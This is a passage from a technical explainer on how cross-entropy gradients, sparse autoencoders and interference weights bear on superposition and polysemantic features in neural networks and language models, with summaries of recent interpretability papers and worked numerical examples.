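The logits are z = Wh, where h is the last hidden state and the rows of W are the class vectors w_k. By the chain rule, the gradient on h is the gradient on the logits multiplied by the transpose of W:

∂L/∂h = Wᵀ(p − y) = Σ_k p_k w_k − w_t

The sum is the expected class vector, the average of all the class vectors weighted by their predicted probabilities. Training therefore pulls h toward the correct class vector and away from the expected one. Once the correct class has nearly all the probability, the two vectors almost cancel and the pull weakens.

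For example, suppose the class vectors for cat, chicken and dog form a triangle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A hidden state h = (−0.17, 1.10) then gives the probabilities 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, and the expected class vector is (−0.19, 0.51). If the picture shows a chicken, the gradient of the loss with respect to h is (0.31, −0.36). Training moves h the opposite way, up and to the left, which is the direction from the expected class vector to the chicken vector.

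For squared error on the logits, the gradient with respect to the last hidden layer is 2Wᵀ(z − y), which is also a weighted sum of class vectors. It differs from the cross-entropy gradient only in the weights.

Only part of the error on the logits gets through this step, because the error has one entry per token in the vocabulary and Wᵀ keeps at most D directions of it. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) measured the lost part in five families of language models, including Llama 3, and found that its length was 95% to 99% of the whole error's length. The lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole error, and the surviving part still has about 14% to 31% of the original length. For comparison, a random 4,096-dimensional subspace would preserve about 18% of the length of an error over 128,000 tokens.

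The hidden layers receive only a compressed version of the error. Godey and Artzi consider this a harmful bottleneck. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, replies that the part lost in compression still trains the class vectors, because their gradient, (p − y)hᵀ, contains the whole error. When Murugan removed that part from the output layer's updates in a small model, the validation loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89.

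### Why this fixes little about earlier layers

Training then passes the error back one layer at a time. As *Backward Lens* (2024) explains, the gradient on a layer's weights is the outer product of the layer's input and the error that arrives from later layers. To see what this does to features, suppose a layer's activations are Σ a_i v_i, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations. Then:

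- the gradient on the direction v_i is a_i g
- the gradient on the strength a_i is v_i · g

On any one input, training therefore pushes all the active features' directions along the same line. If a photo contains floppy ears and fur at equal strength, both directions move by the same amount, and the difference between them stays the same. Only inputs in which the two features have different strengths can move the directions apart. In contrast, every input separates the correct class vector from the others, because it pulls the correct one toward h and pushes the rest away from h.

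That contrast comes from the softmax, which makes the class probabilities sum to 1, so one class can gain probability only if others lose it. Hidden features don't have to sum to a fixed total, so a photo can activate features for floppy ears, fur and grass all at full strength. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, do apply a softmax in the attention layers that move information between tokens, but it divides attention among tokens, not among features.

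*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that as these networks get deeper, their lowest-loss solutions approach neural collapse in the last layer. This helps justify treating the last hidden state as a free variable, as most of the theory does. But the theorem does not describe the features that earlier layers use to produce the collapsed state. It also holds for squared error, so it is not specific to cross-entropy. For transformers, it assumes an inner dimension more than twice the size of the vocabulary, whereas real language models have far fewer dimensions than tokens in their vocabulary.

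### A dense layer that copies a sparse one

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and then compressed one of its hidden layers using squared error. Each of the model's five layers has a feedforward block of 8,192 neurons, where a gate keeps the eight most active neurons for each token and sets the rest to zero.

The gate made the neurons much easier to interpret. To score each neuron, a language model wrote a description of it from the text that activated it most, then used that description to guess whether the neuron was active on other text. Random guessing would score 0.5.

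| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

All four models learned to predict the next token from the same data, so the training objective alone did not make neurons specialise to this degree, even in a layer with 8,192 of them.

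Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense "student" layer with 1,024 neurons to copy the third of the five sparse layers. The student had no gate, and its only objective was to match the sparse layer's outputs as measured by squared error. It reached a normalised error of 0.078. They measured how the sparse neurons map onto the student's neurons in three steps:

1. For one sparse neuron, take all the inputs on which it is active and average each student neuron's activation over them.
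2. Scale these averages so that they add up to 1.
3. Count how many student neurons it takes to reach 80% of the total.

The answer was about 20. The reverse calculation, which measures polysemanticity, showed that each student neuron drew 80% of its total from about 150 sparse neurons. One student neuron combined four sparse neurons with unrelated roles, including one for body parts and one for expressions of time. The student's weights reflected this mixing. A student neuron's weight vector had a cosine of about 0.60 with the weighted average of the corresponding sparse neurons' vectors, compared with 0.15 when the pairing was shuffled.

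The compression step therefore doesn't need cross-entropy, because squared error is enough to produce highly polysemantic neurons when a narrow layer has to reproduce a wide one. This is compatible with the fourth-power-loss study, where squared error made networks ignore half their features, because those networks had a separate output for every feature. The student only has to match 256 output numbers, so it doesn't need to drop whole features to save neurons.

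The experiment does not rule out an earlier role for cross-entropy. The sparse layer learned its features from next-token prediction, which may have determined which features there were to compress. The experiment also lacked a second student trained on a different loss. Its measure counts shared neurons, not overlapping directions. The sparse layer already wrote 8,192 vectors into 256 dimensions, so those vectors overlapped before the student was trained.

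Sparse neurons that were often active together also mapped to more similar sets of student neurons than those that usually weren't. In toy models, by contrast, the features that overlap are usually those that seldom occur together. The measure may explain part of this difference, because two sparse neurons that are active on the same inputs have their averages taken over those inputs.

### What sparse autoencoders find in large models

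In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the true features, so researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Each entry in the list has its own direction and is a candidate feature. The autoencoder's training loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus an L1 penalty that keeps most entries at zero.

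*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest autoencoder had 34 million entries, of which roughly 12 million were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens and about 65% never were. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many entries had clear meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and changing their values changed the model's output in matching ways.

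These results are consistent with many sparse features sharing a smaller space, but the method assumes much of this from the start. Templeton and colleagues started by hypothesizing that features are directions and that they are in superposition. The researchers also choose how many features are on the list, and the penalty enforces the sparsity. Shi and colleagues add that such methods look for features that each occupy a single direction within a single layer, and some features may not fit that description.

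Even when the assumptions hold, the recovered directions can be inaccurate. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on their sparse layer, whose output is always a sum of eight known vectors. They gave the autoencoder the correct number of entries and the correct sparsity, but the average cosine between a true vector and the closest recovered direction was only 0.465.

Interpretable entries also don't necessarily come from training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models with ones trained on copies with random weights. Their interpretability scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. This may be because text already consists of many sparse features, which a random network largely preserves. However, entries in later layers responded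 to a wider range of tokens in trained models, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few.

A random network has not been trained on any loss, so a high interpretability score cannot be evidence for the effect of cross-entropy. Autoencoders could still help test the hypothesis if researchers trained the same model on two different losses and compared the results, with a random model as a baseline.

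### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use sparse autoencoders to put a number on superposition. They add up each entry's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries, which gives each entry a share p_i. The number of effective features is then

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy. Two entries with equal shares count as 2 effective features, but with shares of 90% and 10% they count as only 1.38. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives ψ, and a value above 1 indicates superposition. In 100 toy models, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the models' weights.

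They applied it in several settings:

- **Dropout.** In small networks trained on logic puzzles, dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to 50%, with the sharpest falls in narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature spreads over several neurons to survive the random deletions, which leaves room for fewer features. Neurons can thus become more polysemantic while superposition falls.
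- **Algorithmic tasks.** Networks that reversed or sorted short sequences used about 12 and 10 effective features. As the researchers narrowed the layers, ψ rose to about 1 and stopped there. Narrowing them further made the networks fail instead of increasing superposition. The likely reason is that these tasks need most of their features on every input, so the inputs are not sparse.
- **Pythia-70M.** The count was highest in an early feedforward layer, where about 21,000 entries were active. The paper gives two figures for the number of effective features there, 5,600 and 10,000. With 512 dimensions, that is about 11 or 20 per dimension. The count fell in the middle layers and rose again later.

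The dropout result agrees with the earlier evidence that noise reduces the number of features a network can use, and the results on algorithmic tasks suggest that superposition depends on input sparsity. If overlap began in the output layer and spread backward, we would expect the peak in Pythia-70M to be near the softmax, but it is far from it. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because different layers represent different things.

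Bereska and colleagues also found that adversarial training can increase the number of effective features, although it removed features in the toy model with weak inputs. The number rose to as much as double in wide networks with easy tasks, and fell by up to 60% with harder tasks.

The measure gives little weight to rare or weak features, which supposedly cause the overlap, and this limits how well it can test the hypothesis. The count also depends on the autoencoder's settings. With a weak sparsity penalty, the count kept growing as the list got longer, because the autoencoder split single features into several entries. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks under identical settings rather than treating F as a literal count.

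### Interference weights

Overlap in a hidden layer also affects how features connect to the logits. If a feature with direction v_i feeds directly into the output layer at strength a_i, it adds a_i(w_k · v_i) to the logit of class k. The inner product w_k · v_i acts as a weight from the feature to the logit, although the network does not store it. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these inner products virtual weights.

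The network cannot set its virtual weights independently, because they are all inner products of vectors in D dimensions. For example, if three features and their class vectors form the same triangle, each feature has a virtual weight of −1/2 to the other two logits. These are called interference weights, and they exist only because the directions overlap.

Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, starting from different random weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so a size cutoff would not separate them. Olah and colleagues propose two definitions of an interference weight: the difference between the observed weight and the ideal one,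 or a weight whose removal does not raise the loss. They call the work preliminary and advise low confidence in it.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) recreated the harder task and ranked the virtual weights by importance. Keeping only the highest-ranked weights gave a lower loss than the full model. Interference weights in this model are therefore a side effect of overlap that raises the loss.

These toy models have no softmax, but we can calculate how interference would change a cross-entropy loss. If an interference weight adds 1 to the logit of a wrong token that has probability p, the loss rises by log(1 + p(e − 1)). That is about 0.002 for a token with a probability of 0.001, and 0.30 for one with a probability of 0.2. Squared error would rise by 1 in both cases if the logit had been at its target. So, as with noise on the logits, cross-entropy penalises interference weights mainly when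 they make a plausible wrong token more likely.

### Do transformers perform implicit regression?

Actor, Gruber and Cyr (2025) argue in *Interpreting Transformer Architectures as Implicit Multinomial Regression* that each transformer block acts like a step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. Multinomial regression is the statisticians' name for a linear classifier with a softmax. If they are right, the softmax plays a role in every layer.

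They start from the gradient on the hidden state, Σ_k p_k w_k − w_t. Its first term is an average of vectors weighted by a softmax, which is also what an attention layer computes. They then split a descent step into two parts:

1. Subtract the softmax-weighted average from the hidden state.
2. Add the correct class vector.

The first part resembles an attention layer, and the second resembles a linear layer. Both parts add their output to the network's existing activations, as layers in a transformer do. A similar derivation with a quadratic model leads to self-attention, in which tokens attend to other tokens in the same text.

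The resemblance is real but gives the hypothesis little support. The second part of the step requires the correct label, which a network does not have when it makes a prediction. The derivation also uses the same weights in every block and leaves out feedforward and normalisation layers. Actor and colleagues acknowledge these limits and report no experiments on whether the blocks of a trained transformer behave this way.

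Their link to superposition is weaker still. They call the support indirect and base it on one-hot labels being the sparsest way to represent categories. But one-hot labels are perpendicular and need one dimension per class, so they are sparse features that don't overlap.
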